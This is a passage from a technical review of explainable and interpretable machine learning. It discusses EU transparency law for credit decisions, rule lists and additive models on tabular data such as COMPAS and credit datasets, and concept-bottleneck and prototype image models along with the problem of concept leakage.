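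Oh and Jin argue that neither better accuracy nor better explanations will close the gap between explaining a model and explaining nature. A model that predicts perfectly can still use a different mechanism from nature's, and a more detailed explanation only adds detail about the model. They include accounts of the circuits inside a network in this argument, since these describe how the network computes something, not how nature does.

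They distinguish between concluding that a phenomenon works the way an explanation describes and concluding only that it might. The model and its explanation can't establish the first conclusion on their own. They argue that even the weaker conclusion needs outside support, because nothing in the explanation distinguishes a promising mechanism from a useful coincidence in the training data. That support could come from established theory, similar systems that scientists already understand, or an experiment.

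This is partly a matter of definition, since Oh and Jin take "structure" to mean causes and mechanisms, and accuracy on ordinary data doesn't test those. If a model also correctly predicted what happens when researchers intervene on its inputs, a faithful explanation of it would be much better evidence of cause. Oh and Jin would count those interventions as outside evidence, but the scientist has to do the experiment whether or not they are classified that way.

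The cancer-trial study has the same gap. Even a correctly interpreted Shapley value would describe trials recreated from patient records, and applying that result to a real trial requires a separate argument.

### What European law asks for

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". A deployer is whoever uses the system, such as a bank that buys a credit-scoring model, so this article doesn't entitle the bank's customers to an explanation. Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

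The high-risk duties, including Article 13, don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on July 27, 2026. The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that the law moved the duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

EU data-protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. Case C-203/22, which the Court of Justice decided in February 2025, concerned an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile-phone contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that a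 company could explain how far a change in the customer's data would have led to a different result.

That suggestion is close to the direct querying that Bilodeau and colleagues propose. But the ruling doesn't settle which changes to try, whether to try them one at a time or together, or what to do if a retrained model would give a different answer. The AI Act has similar gaps, with no maximum error for an explanation, no test of faithfulness and no requirement that explanations hold after retraining. European standards bodies are supposed to define "sufficiently transparent", but according to *The Explainability Trilemma*, they missed their original target of August 2025.

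Caraker and colleagues think Article 13 already requires providers to disclose that rankings of correlated features are unstable. They describe this as their own interpretation, which no regulator has reviewed. The interpretation goes too far as a general rule, since Article 13 doesn't require a feature ranking. It is more convincing if the provider gives deployers such a ranking and expects them to use it.

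### What a usable specification would state

Caraker and colleagues offer a template for disclosing this instability. The provider lists the features that form a correlated group, gives the correlation threshold, and estimates how often their order flips when the model is retrained. The provider also tells readers to treat those features as interchangeable and says that the order of the groups themselves is stable. In a second version, the provider reports each group's total contribution and its share of the whole.

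Reporting features by group is a good idea. In data on credit-card customers in Taiwan, two monthly bill amounts with a correlation of 0.95 still swapped places in importance 16% of the time after averaging over 25 models. A customer doesn't need to know which of the two months counted more, so a notice could just say "recent bill amounts". In data on German loans, the one unstable pair examined was the applicant's job and whether they had their own telephone. Neither was among the four most important features overall, so this instability might not affect many notices.

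The template overstates stability, however. Under it, the order of two groups counts as stable if a test statistic for the gap between them exceeds 1.96. With 25 models, a statistic of 1.96 corresponds to an average gap of only 0.39 standard deviations between models (1.96/√25). By Caraker and colleagues' flip-rate formula, about 35% of single models would then put the groups in the opposite order. Their figure of 2.5% for this threshold is right for averages over 25 models, not for the single model that a bank uses.

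Calling features "interchangeable" can also mislead an applicant if the model in use relies on only one of them, as in the earlier example of income-only models.

The template also covers only stability. A specification that an auditor could check would have to state what question the explanation answers, what it compares the applicant with, how much error is acceptable, which kinds of stability the lender tested, and where the method fails. For a credit notice, it might look like this, with invented numbers:

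| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Which factors account for the gap between this applicant's score and the scores of people who barely passed? |
| Comparison | All applicants in the past year within a stated distance above the passing score. Balance, limit and card use change together. |
| Tolerance | For at least 95% of declined applicants, replacing the named factors with typical values from the comparison group reverses the decision. |
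| Stability | At least 90% of declined applicants keep the same named factors when the lender retrains the model on resampled data, and when it redraws the comparison group. |
| Known failures | The method splits joint effects, so it can omit a factor whose correction alone would reverse the decision. It doesn't show what causes people to default. |

The tolerance is the hardest item to fill in. A test based on reversing the decision suits a notice meant to show applicants where they fell short. For a notice meant to expose discrimination, a better test would be whether it names a protected characteristic, or a close substitute, whenever the model relies on one. A method could pass either test and fail the other, so the lender has to state the notice's purpose before setting the tolerance.

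The figures also hold only for the kind of applicant the lender tested them on. *The Explainability Trilemma* recommends stating which inputs a claim of faithfulness covers and monitoring for changes. A lender that tested its notices on homeowners and then started lending to students would have to test the notices again.

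## Rule lists and additive models on tabular data

A lender that must give accurate reasons could use a model that people can read instead of approximating an unreadable one. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should generally use readable models. She is a computer scientist at Duke University who has built interpretable models for criminal justice, medicine and credit. Her argument is most persuasive for tabular data, where each row is a case and each column is a meaningful feature, such as income or age.

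Rudin writes that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model everywhere would be a copy that people could use instead. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, a user can't tell whether a given case is in the other 10%. Rudin is right about explanations that stand in for an entire model. As noted earlier, though, a narrow question about a complicated model can still have an exactly correct answer.

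An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs but compute them differently. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses race could imitate COMPAS well even if COMPAS doesn't use race.

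She also describes practical problems with COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake. A judge may also want to adjust for facts that the score leaves out, such as the seriousness of the current crime, but can't do this properly without knowing what the score already includes.

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. In her work predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set, while understanding the results and correcting the data improved performance significantly. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest that asked entrants to build a black box and explain it. Rudin's team instead entered an interpretable model, which won a prize, and she reports no difference in performance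 between the two kinds of model.

Rudin accepts that deep learning is far better for images and that interpretable models can take more computing time and expertise to build. She says she has not found a high-stakes problem that needed a black-box model. Her wide experience makes this useful testimony, but it isn't a survey of such problems.

### Why an accurate simple model might exist

Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect that accurate simple models exist. When many models perform about equally well on a data set (a large "Rashomon set"), at least one of them is probably simple.

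Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, prove a version of this under two conditions. If two models are a distance δ apart, their losses must differ by at most Kδ, and every model in the Rashomon set must have a simple model within distance δ. The best model then has a simple neighbour whose loss is at most Kδ higher. That neighbour belongs to the Rashomon set if Kδ is within the margin that defines the set. A larger Rashomon set has room for more separate balls of radius δ, and each ball contains at least one simple model.

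The second condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, and it is harder to meet if "simple" means short. A rule list divides the inputs into regions and gives one answer for each. Semenova and colleagues cite a result that the error of approximating a fairly smooth function this way shrinks at the rate N^(−1/d), where N is the number of regions and d the number of features. With ten features, halving that error takes 1,024 times as many regions. An accurate rule list may therefore exist but be far too long to read. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice.

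The size of the Rashomon set isn't enough by itself either. Semenova and colleagues illustrate its value by imagining that the simple models are a random sample of the complex ones, an assumption they call artificial. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are good, a sample of 526 is enough for their guarantee to hold with 99% probability. But when they estimated the share of good models among decision trees of depth seven, even the larger values were only about 10⁻³⁷ percent. A random sample would need more than 10³⁹ trees to be likely to contain a good one. So if short models often do well, it must be because they are much better than randomly chosen complex ones.

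The experiments by Semenova and colleagues are more useful to practitioners. The team trained five kinds of model, from logistic regression to boosted trees, on 38 data sets. Whenever the estimated share of good models was relatively large, all five performed within about 5% of one another, but they sometimes performed alike when the share was small too. The results suggest an easy test: run several standard algorithms, and look harder for a simple model if they perform about equally well. However, the team counted a model as good if its error was up to 5 percentage points above the best, and a lender might find that much extra error expensive.

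The later paper *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) attributes the good performance of simple models to noise. In its analysis, random variation in the outcomes makes a model's measured loss vary more between samples. A flexible model then has more chance patterns to fit, and a simpler model loses less by ignoring them. On 19 data sets, the share of good models fell as the model class became more complex.

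*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) says the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity disappears when there is enough noise and the simple models represent the complex ones well enough. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) mentions the opposite case, in which a complicated function determines the outcomes exactly. Loan defaults and arrests probably meet the noise condition, because they depend on many events that the data don't record. Photograph labelling probably doesn't, because people usually agree on what a photograph shows.

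### How a program finds the best rule list

A rule list is a series of if-then rules, and the first rule that fits a case decides it. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, present CORELS, a program that finds the list with the lowest value of

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

λ is the penalty for each rule, so at λ = 0.005, a rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by more than half a percentage point.

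They applied CORELS to the records of 6,907 defendants in Broward County, Florida, to predict who would be charged with a new crime within two years. It works like this:

1. Turn the features into conditions with one or two parts, such as "male and aged 18–20". There were about 122 of these.
2. Build lists from the top, one condition at a time. Each rule predicts the more common outcome among the people who reach it and meet its condition.
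3. Discard hopeless beginnings. Suppose the best complete list so far has a value of 0.35. If another list's first two rules already misclassify 35% of all defendants, every list that starts with them has a value of at least 0.36, because later rules can't undo those mistakes.
4. If two beginnings contain the same conditions in a different order, keep only the better one.
5. Stop when there is nothing left to try. The best list found is then certain to be the best possible one on the training data, given these conditions and this λ.

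There are more than 200 million ways to choose and order four of 122 conditions, so discarding whole groups of lists saves a great deal of work. CORELS usually found the best list within seconds and proved it was the best within about ten minutes.

Angelino and colleagues trained it ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the data each time. In seven runs it found these rules, though not always in this order:

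- If the defendant is male and aged 18–20, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, if they are aged 21–22 and have two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, if they have more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, predict no new charge.

The other three runs added a rule for people aged 23–25 with two or three prior offences, so the prediction for a 24-year-old with two prior offences would depend on which tenth of the data the researchers left out.

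The lists predicted correctly for 66.5% of the defendants left out of training, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS when a medium or high score counted as predicting a new charge. The difference is much smaller than the variation between runs. Neither method predicts very well, since always predicting no new charge would be right 54% of the time.

This well-known comparison shows that COMPAS, a secret score with more than 130 factors, did no better than three or four rules. It is weak evidence on whether readable models can match complex ones because, according to Rudin, experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and it would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. Angelino and colleagues also report matching the accuracy of methods such as random forests, which is more relevant to that question.

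Both COMPAS and the rule lists wrongly predicted a new charge more often for Black defendants than for white ones. The lists show a likely reason, because they rely on youth and prior offences, and the Black defendants in these data tended to be younger and averaged 4.4 prior crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. When the researchers let CORELS use race, none of the best lists included it. Leaving out race doesn't make the lists fair, but people can read the rules when they debate whether the lists are fair.

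### How to read an additive model

A rule list like this one only answers yes or no. An additive model gives a score, which it calculates as

F(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here f₀ is a constant, each fᵢ is a function of one feature and can be drawn as a graph, and each fᵢⱼ is a function of two features and can be drawn as a heat map. According to the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), statisticians proposed the version without the fᵢⱼ terms in 1986, and researchers added those terms in 2013.

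The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which followed in 2019, learns these functions by boosting. It fits a very small tree to the model's remaining errors using only one feature, adds a fraction of the tree's output to the model, and moves on to the next feature. It cycles through all the features many times, then sums each feature's trees to get that feature's graph. It treats a limited number of pairs of features similarly.

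Here is a prediction from an invented credit model that works on the log-odds of default:

| Term | Applicant's value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | | −2.2 |
| Card use | 80% of limit | +0.9 |
| Missed payments | 1 | +0.7 |
| Income | $60,000 | −0.3 |
| Card use and length of credit history together | 80%, 1 year | +0.4 |
| Total | | −0.5 |

Log-odds of −0.5 correspond to a 38% probability of default. If the graphs show a card-use term of 0.1 and a joint term of 0 at 30% card use, the total would be −1.7, and the probability would fall to 15%.

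The contributions are the actual numbers the model adds up to get its output, not estimates of them. The graphs also solve the problem that Bilodeau and colleagues identified, because anyone who sees the graphs of models A and B can tell whether a pay rise would help. If a lender sends the applicant only "card use: +0.9", the applicant has just an attribution and loses this advantage.

Terms for pairs of features bring back the earlier problem of dividing joint effects, since the 0.4 belongs to neither card use nor credit history alone. The division between single and joint terms is also partly arbitrary. If someone adds 0.2 to the card-use term for everyone above 70% and subtracts 0.2 from the joint term for the same people, every prediction stays the same but card use looks more important. The software therefore needs a convention for separating the terms, and users need to know it.

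### What recent comparisons say about accuracy

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent benchmark of interpretable models. It covers 137 data sets on which the models predict a number and 79 on which they choose between two classes. For predicting numbers, the EBM and symbolic regression, which searches for a mathematical formula that fits the data, did best, and plain linear models did worst. For choosing between classes, the EBM had a slight advantage, but most methods' results overlapped, and a data set's characteristics didn't reliably predict which method would do best.

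So the choice of interpretable model can matter a lot. A linear model's poor predictions of house prices are weak evidence about how well an EBM would do. But Billa and colleagues didn't include boosted trees or ordinary neural networks, so their benchmark can't show how much accuracy people give up by choosing an interpretable model.

Boosted trees are the hardest models to match on tabular data. *Symbolic Branch Networks* (2025) describes them as the usual baseline and says they often beat general-purpose neural networks. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) reports that the EBM is consistently competitive with XGBoost and random forests on several standard data sets, including the census income data. That comparison comes from the documentation of InterpretML, the software package that includes the EBM, so an independent test would carry more weight. Billa and colleagues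 also cite work by Kruschel and colleagues that found strong evidence against a general trade-off, though it looked mainly at additive models.

On many tabular problems a good additive model probably loses little accuracy, but the loss on a new data set is unknown until someone measures it. The evidence above doesn't support the stronger claim that "accuracy need not suffer". Rudin suggests that organisations introducing a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This rule seems sensible because it doesn't require anyone to settle first whether interpretable models are less accurate in general. An organisation could still report the accuracy of a carelessly built interpretable model, although Rudin expects the risk of public criticism to discourage this.

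A black box can also help people build a readable model. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) trained boosted trees and then selected between 5 and 30 rules from them. On four data sets, these rules beat interpretable models of the same size built by other methods. This fits Rudin's view that black boxes are useful during development, as long as the final model is readable.

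Interpretable models can be slower to train as well as less accurate. Billa and colleagues found that methods that explicitly search for small models took significantly longer to train. Additive models may become faster to train. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a neural network that estimates all the graphs of an additive model for a new data set in a single pass.

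### Equally good models that give different reasons

An interpretable model is its own explanation, so the two can't differ, but the conflict over retraining remains. The earlier models F = 2a + b and G = a + 2b are both fully readable and about equally accurate, but they rank the features in opposite orders, so the proof by Caraker and colleagues applies to them too.

Semenova and colleagues mention the extreme case of a model that includes a person's age in both years and days. If the correct effect is 0.1 per year of age, a model could put all of it on the years feature, all of it on the days feature, or split it between them in any proportion. Every version makes the same predictions, and each one's coefficients exactly describe its own calculation.

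Rudin regards this instability as an advantage. If many models are equally accurate, an expert can choose the one that makes most sense or add constraints without losing accuracy. She notes that some researchers disagree. Her view is reasonable for a hospital choosing a risk score, where everyone wants a model that doctors can check. But a lender with the same freedom could choose the model whose reasons are least embarrassing. The reasons in its letters would be true of the model, but the lender would have determined them by choosing that model.

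Some training methods reduce the instability. The EBM updates its model in small steps, one feature at a time, so it tends to split the effect between two nearly identical features. A larger penalty for each rule, λ, also helps. Angelino and colleagues found that the best lists hardly changed across runs when λ was large enough to keep them short, and varied more when a smaller λ let them grow. In that case shorter lists are also more stable, though they may be less accurate.

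### Rule lists too long to read

The computer scientist Zachary Lipton argued in 2016 that the form of a rule list, decision tree or linear model doesn't by itself make it interpretable. A very long rule list or a linear model with thousands of terms can be harder to understand than a small neural network. He distinguished between a model that a person can work through in full and one whose parts each make sense. Billa and colleagues use the same distinction, counting decision trees as the first kind and EBMs as the second.

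His objection is correct, and people who build these models take it into account. Billa and colleagues limited decision trees to a depth of six because deeper ones can have hundreds or thousands of nodes. Even at that depth, a tree can have 64 leaves. An additive model with 30 features has 30 graphs and up to 435 pairwise interactions. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) notes that when a model adds up many weighted rules, each rule is readable but the combination may not be. In a rule list, the 40th rule applies only to people whom the first 39 didn't cover, so nobody can understand it without reading those 39.

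Rudin answers that a long model can still give short explanations. Suppose a lender denies a loan if any of several hundred conditions holds, such as "at least four bad past trades" or "a recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades". A rejected applicant needs to see only one condition that applies to them, and it is a true and sufficient reason for the denial. In Günther and colleagues' terms, the condition is a perfect anchor, and the lender doesn't have to test it because it is part of the model.

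The short reason doesn't always tell the applicant how to get approved. If three of the conditions for denial apply, the lender would have to list all three and check that the applicant's changes didn't trigger a fourth. Short explanations also work only for denials, because an approval means that none of the several hundred conditions applied. Rudin assumes that nobody needs a reason for being approved. Most borrowers don't, but an auditor who wants to know why the lender approved some applicants and not others would have to read the entire model.

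## Image models that predict through concepts or prototypes

People can read a rule list or an additive model because each column in its data table has a name. An image model's inputs are pixel values, about 150,000 of them for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, and a rule about any one of them would mean nothing to a reader. To make an image model interpretable by design, researchers have to make it predict through variables that people can recognise, such as "black wings".

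### Concepts as a middle step

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split the model into two stages. The first stage, g, is a neural network that estimates a list of concepts from the image x. The second stage, f, sees only that list and predicts the answer:

ŷ = f(g(x))

The training images need labels for the concepts, c, as well as for the answer, y. In joint training, both stages learn together by minimising the sum of two losses:

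L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

The first loss is the error in the answer, the second is the error in the concepts, and λ sets the weight of the concept error. In sequential training, g first learns to predict the concepts, and f then learns from g's estimates. In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels and receives g's estimates only when the model is in use.

Koh and colleagues tried all three on two tasks. One was grading 36,369 knee X-rays for arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts that radiologists had assessed, such as bone spurs. The other was sorting 11,788 photographs of birds into 200 species, using 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour. The standard model in the last row does not use concepts.

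| Training | Knees: root-mean-square error in the grade | Birds: share misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard model | 0.441 | 17.5% |

"Concept Bottleneck Models" describes its concept models as comparable to the standard ones. That is true for the knee X-rays, where concepts seem to have helped a little, and a sequential model trained on a quarter of the data did as well as a standard model trained on all of it. On the birds, using concepts raised the error rate by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and by more than 6 with the other two methods. The gap is larger still when the comparison is with a network that learned the concepts as a side task but didn't predict through them, which got 16.2% wrong.

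Concepts helped more when the backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own kind of background for training and reshuffled the backgrounds for testing. The standard model misclassified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48% to 50% for the concept models. Their explanation is that many species share a concept such as black wings, so the concept predictor g is trained on it against many backgrounds and is less likely to rely on any one of them.

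### How a user corrects a concept

This design is attractive mainly because a user can change a concept and see the answer change. Suppose the second stage computes the grade as 0.8 × narrowing + 0.5 × spurs (an invented formula), and g estimates both concepts at 2, so the grade is 2.6. If a radiologist notices that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and sets spurs to 0, the grade drops to 1.6.

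Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing g's estimates with the recorded labels. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. No radiologist took part, so this shows the effect of accurate corrections, not of those a busy doctor would make. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the bird results are even more optimistic. They gave every photograph of a species the same concept labels, chosen by majority vote, so a "corrected" wing colour is the usual colour for that species and can give the model information that isn't visible in the photograph.

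Corrections don't always help. When λ was so low that a joint knee model learned mostly to predict the grade, replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased its error. The second stage had evidently learned to use concept scores whose meanings didn't match their labels.

### How a score carries more than its name

This is concept leakage, and a small invented example shows how it arises. A model has to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd, and its only concept is "is a 4". These are its scores for four digits:

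| Digit | Score for "is a 4" | Rounded | Odd? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 | 0 | no |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0 | no |
| 7 | 0.03 | 0 | yes |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0 | yes |

The first stage is right every time, since none of these digits is a 4. But a 9 looks more like a 4 than a 2 does, so it gets a higher score. The second stage can learn to answer "odd" whenever the score is above 0.01, and it will also be right every time. A reader of the explanation sees an accurate concept and an accurate answer, and may conclude that knowing whether these digits are 4s helps determine whether they are odd.

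Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, produced a more extreme version with real networks. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits, leaving half odd and half even, and trained the first stage on the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both labels were "no" for every image, so they contained no information. They then froze the first stage and trained the second to tell odd from even using the two concept scores. If the scores had also contained no information, the second stage would have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

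Although the first stage was not trained to help tell odd digits from even ones, its scores were useful for this because they are continuous numbers that vary with the whole image. The "is a 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with the direction in which the images varied most, and that direction alone is enough to classify 86% of the digits correctly.

Joint training makes leakage worse because the error in the answer also adjusts the first stage, which trains it to pass on any information that helps the second stage. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with three independent hidden numbers. The answer is "yes" if at least two of them are positive, but the model has concepts only for the signs of the first two. Those signs determine the answer unless they differ, in which case it depends on the sign of the third number. A network that used the two true signs scored 0.875, the best possible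 with only those signs, on a measure of how well it ranked "yes" cases above "no" cases, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The jointly trained model scored 0.999, so its two concept scores must also have carried the sign of the third number.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found the same thing on the knee X-rays by limiting each model to a single concept. Models that received the concept's true value had errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Joint models, which had only their own estimate of it, had errors between 0.44 and 0.50. Unless the labels are noisy, an estimate of a concept can give better predictions than the true value only if it contains other information.

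Margeloiu and colleagues say that sequential models performed about as well as the true concepts, and that this suggests the leak comes from joint training. But in their results, the sequential models did slightly better than the true concepts in nine of ten cases and equalled them in the tenth. This fits the digit experiment, in which the first stage leaked information before anyone had introduced the task.

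Margeloiu and colleagues also made saliency maps of the bird models, which give another reason to doubt the concept names. The map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and the map for "leg color" didn't highlight the leg. This is weak evidence on its own, since saliency maps can mislead, and they concede that the maps may be unsuited to the purpose. But a simple explanation could be the way the bird data are labelled. If all crows have the label "black wings", a network can recognise a crow by its beak and predict black wings without using any information from the wings.

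### What it costs to stop the leak

One remedy is to pass on only hard concepts, which are either 0 or 1. In the table of digits, rounding turns every score into 0, so the second stage can do no better than chance. Another remedy is independent training, in which the second stage learns from the true concept labels and so does not learn that a score of 0.03 tends to go with odd digits.

Both remedies remove information that was making the model more accurate. On the bird images, independent training had an error 4.1 points higher than joint training. On the knee images, the gap depended on how many concepts the model had. With all ten, independent and joint training had errors of 0.44 and 0.42. With one concept, independent training had errors of 0.58 to 0.79, far above those of the joint models. A nearly complete list of concepts leaves little to leak, but much of a joint model's accuracy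 may come from leakage when the list is short.

Hard concepts, which allow only yes-or-no answers, can also carry unintended information. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts, chosen at random, could capture more about the images than one might expect. The number of possible combinations helps explain this, since ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 kinds of image.

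Two other remedies failed in their tests. One gave the two-concept model a spare, unlabelled variable for the missing third concept, but the variable didn't reliably learn it and sometimes learned the first two instead. The other made the concept scores uncorrelated, but uncorrelated variables can still carry information about each other. For example, if u is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then u and u² have a correlation of zero, even though u determines u² completely.

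*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that the search for a remedy for leakage is partly a mistake. Labels are expensive, and nobody can list in advance every concept a task will need. A model that has to recognise reptiles without the concept "scales" will do badly unless it gets that information some other way. As concepts were removed from the bird task, models that limit leakage lost more accuracy than joint models. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when the model stays accurate and still responds properly to corrections, and he proposes training models to predict well when someone supplies all the true concepts.

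This is a good argument about usefulness, and training for corrections deals directly with the failure that Koh and colleagues saw. It is less convincing about explanation. Espinosa Zarlenga answers the objection that users can't reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning from its concepts by saying that this is true of every concept model with an incomplete list, leaky or not. But if the second stage receives only hard concepts that don't leak, those concepts fully account for the model's prediction, even if it is poor, though they can't account for the right answer. A hospital might reasonably accept some leakage in exchange for accuracy, but the model's explanations would then be less faithful. He also leaves aside the danger that leaked information includes a spurious shortcut, which he considers a legitimate concern but not specific to concept models.

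### This looks like that

Prototype networks avoid the need for concept labels by using pictures instead of words. The best-known is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li, Rudin and others introduced in 2019 in *This Looks Like That*. It classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs:

1. A neural network divides the image into a grid of patches and describes each patch by a list of numbers, z.
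2. Each species has several prototypes. A prototype, p, is a list of the same length, and training sets it equal to the list for an actual patch in a training image of that species, so the model can display that patch.
3. The model computes the similarity between each patch and each prototype:

   log((‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε))

4. It keeps each prototype's highest similarity anywhere in the image, and a weighted sum of these gives the score for each species.

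Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If it is 0.0001, a patch at a squared distance of 0.1 from the prototype has a similarity of 2.4, and one at a squared distance of 10 has a similarity of only 0.1. The explanation shows the patch beside the prototype with their similarity, such as one head beside another that the model scores as similar.

The model actually uses the similarity score, so in that sense the explanation is faithful. But the score comes from comparing two lists of numbers produced by a neural network, while the user compares two pictures. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann et al., 2021) showed that the two comparisons can disagree. Adding noise too faint for people to notice could make the network match a prototype to a part of the bird that looks nothing like it. JPEG compression, which is much more common than deliberate noise, could also distort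 the similarities.

This resembles concept leakage, but with a picture instead of a label. Even when two patches look alike, the display doesn't show whether the model matched them on colour, shape, texture or compression artefacts. A user who sees two brown heads will probably assume the match was based on colour or shape.

### An opponent that picks misleading concepts

Models with hundreds of concepts need to show users a short selection, and that selection can mislead even if every concept score is right. Suppose one network selects the concepts and another classifies the image from that selection. In training, the two could learn a code in which the first always selects "wheels" for a cat and "wings" for a dog, whatever the values of those concepts. The second would then classify every image correctly from the choice of concept, even though the concepts shown to users had nothing to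 do with cats or dogs.

*Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) adds an opponent that makes such codes fail. One network, Merlin, selects a few concepts that support the right answer. Another, Morgana, selects the same number to mislead the classifier, Arthur. Arthur receives only the selected concepts, without being told which network selected them, and may decline to answer. If Arthur relied on the code, Morgana could select "wheels" for a dog and make it answer "cat". Training therefore pushes Arthur towards concepts whose values distinguish the animals.

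Two error rates measure how often Arthur is wrong with Merlin's selection and how often Morgana gets him to give a wrong answer. If both are low, a theorem guarantees that Merlin's concepts carry information about the right class. The theorem also assumes limits on how the concepts are correlated and on how much weaker Morgana is than Merlin, and neither quantity can in general be estimated from data. Turan and colleagues therefore treat the theorem as motivation and don't measure its bound in their experiments.

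Even with both limits in place, the guarantee would cover only the selection of concepts. The concept scores come from an earlier network that stays frozen. If its score for "wheels" actually tracks grey backgrounds, Merlin and Morgana will be selecting grey backgrounds whenever they select "wheels".

### Whether the trade-off is an artefact of design

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, offer a general theory of interpretable models. They claim it shows that "the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of model design". The theory assumes a user who has a fixed vocabulary of concepts and limited time, and it calls a model interpretable for that user if three conditions hold:

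- Whenever a change to the input raises a concept in the user's judgment, it also raises the model's score for that concept.
- A change that leaves all the concept scores the same leaves the output the same.
- The output depends on the concepts through a formula simple enough for the user, such as a weighted sum.

Leakage can satisfy all three conditions. In the table of digits, the user would say that neither a 2 nor a 7 is a 4, so the first condition doesn't limit how their scores compare. The other two conditions are met because the output depends only on the concept score and the formula is simple. Barbiero and colleagues guard against leakage in their language-model experiments by training the second stage on true concept labels, but their definition of interpretability doesn't require this training method.

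The theory also accepts that concepts can cost accuracy. If I(Y; ·) is the amount of information that something carries about the right answer Y, then

I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; C) ≤ I(Y; Z)

where Z is the input, C the concepts and Ŷ the prediction. Information that the concepts omit can't reach a prediction that uses only the concepts. Barbiero and colleagues get it back by adding a residual, r, which sees the whole input:

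output = F(c) + r(z)

Other concept models have residuals too, but these models impose two requirements. The first, isolation, is that the residual has no influence on how the concept part learns, so switching the residual off leaves the same model that training on concepts alone would have produced. The second, consistency, is that changing a concept has the same effect on the output whether the residual is on or off.

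Both are worth having, but they don't make the whole prediction interpretable, because the design recovers accuracy by using information that the concepts don't cover. Suppose the concept part contributes 0.5 to the score for "apple" and the residual contributes 2. If the score drops by 0.5 when the user marks the fruit as not round, with or without the residual, the model is consistent, but four-fifths of the original score still came from unnamed information. Two fruits with identical concepts can also get different outputs, which breaks the second condition for the model as a whole. Barbiero and colleagues say that most models with a residual break that condition, but they list their own model as satisfying it, apparently because the concept part can be separated out.

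They tested the idea on very small language models, each with four layers, 4 to 10 million parameters and a vocabulary of 2,000 word pieces. The models learned from a corpus based on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The concept models used 623 automatically extracted concepts. One followed the design of Steerling-8B, Guide Labs' much larger language model.

Without a residual, the trade-off was severe. The concept model had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary language model, or over 3 bits more loss per word piece. Adding the paper's new residual closed most of the gap and gave the best result of the four concept models, though this model also had about 40% more parameters than the ordinary one. The abstract says that such models "match the performance" of ordinary ones, but the results section says only that residuals close most of the gap. Switching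 the residual off returned perplexity to about the level of the model with concepts alone, so most of the recovered accuracy came from the residual, which has no named concepts.

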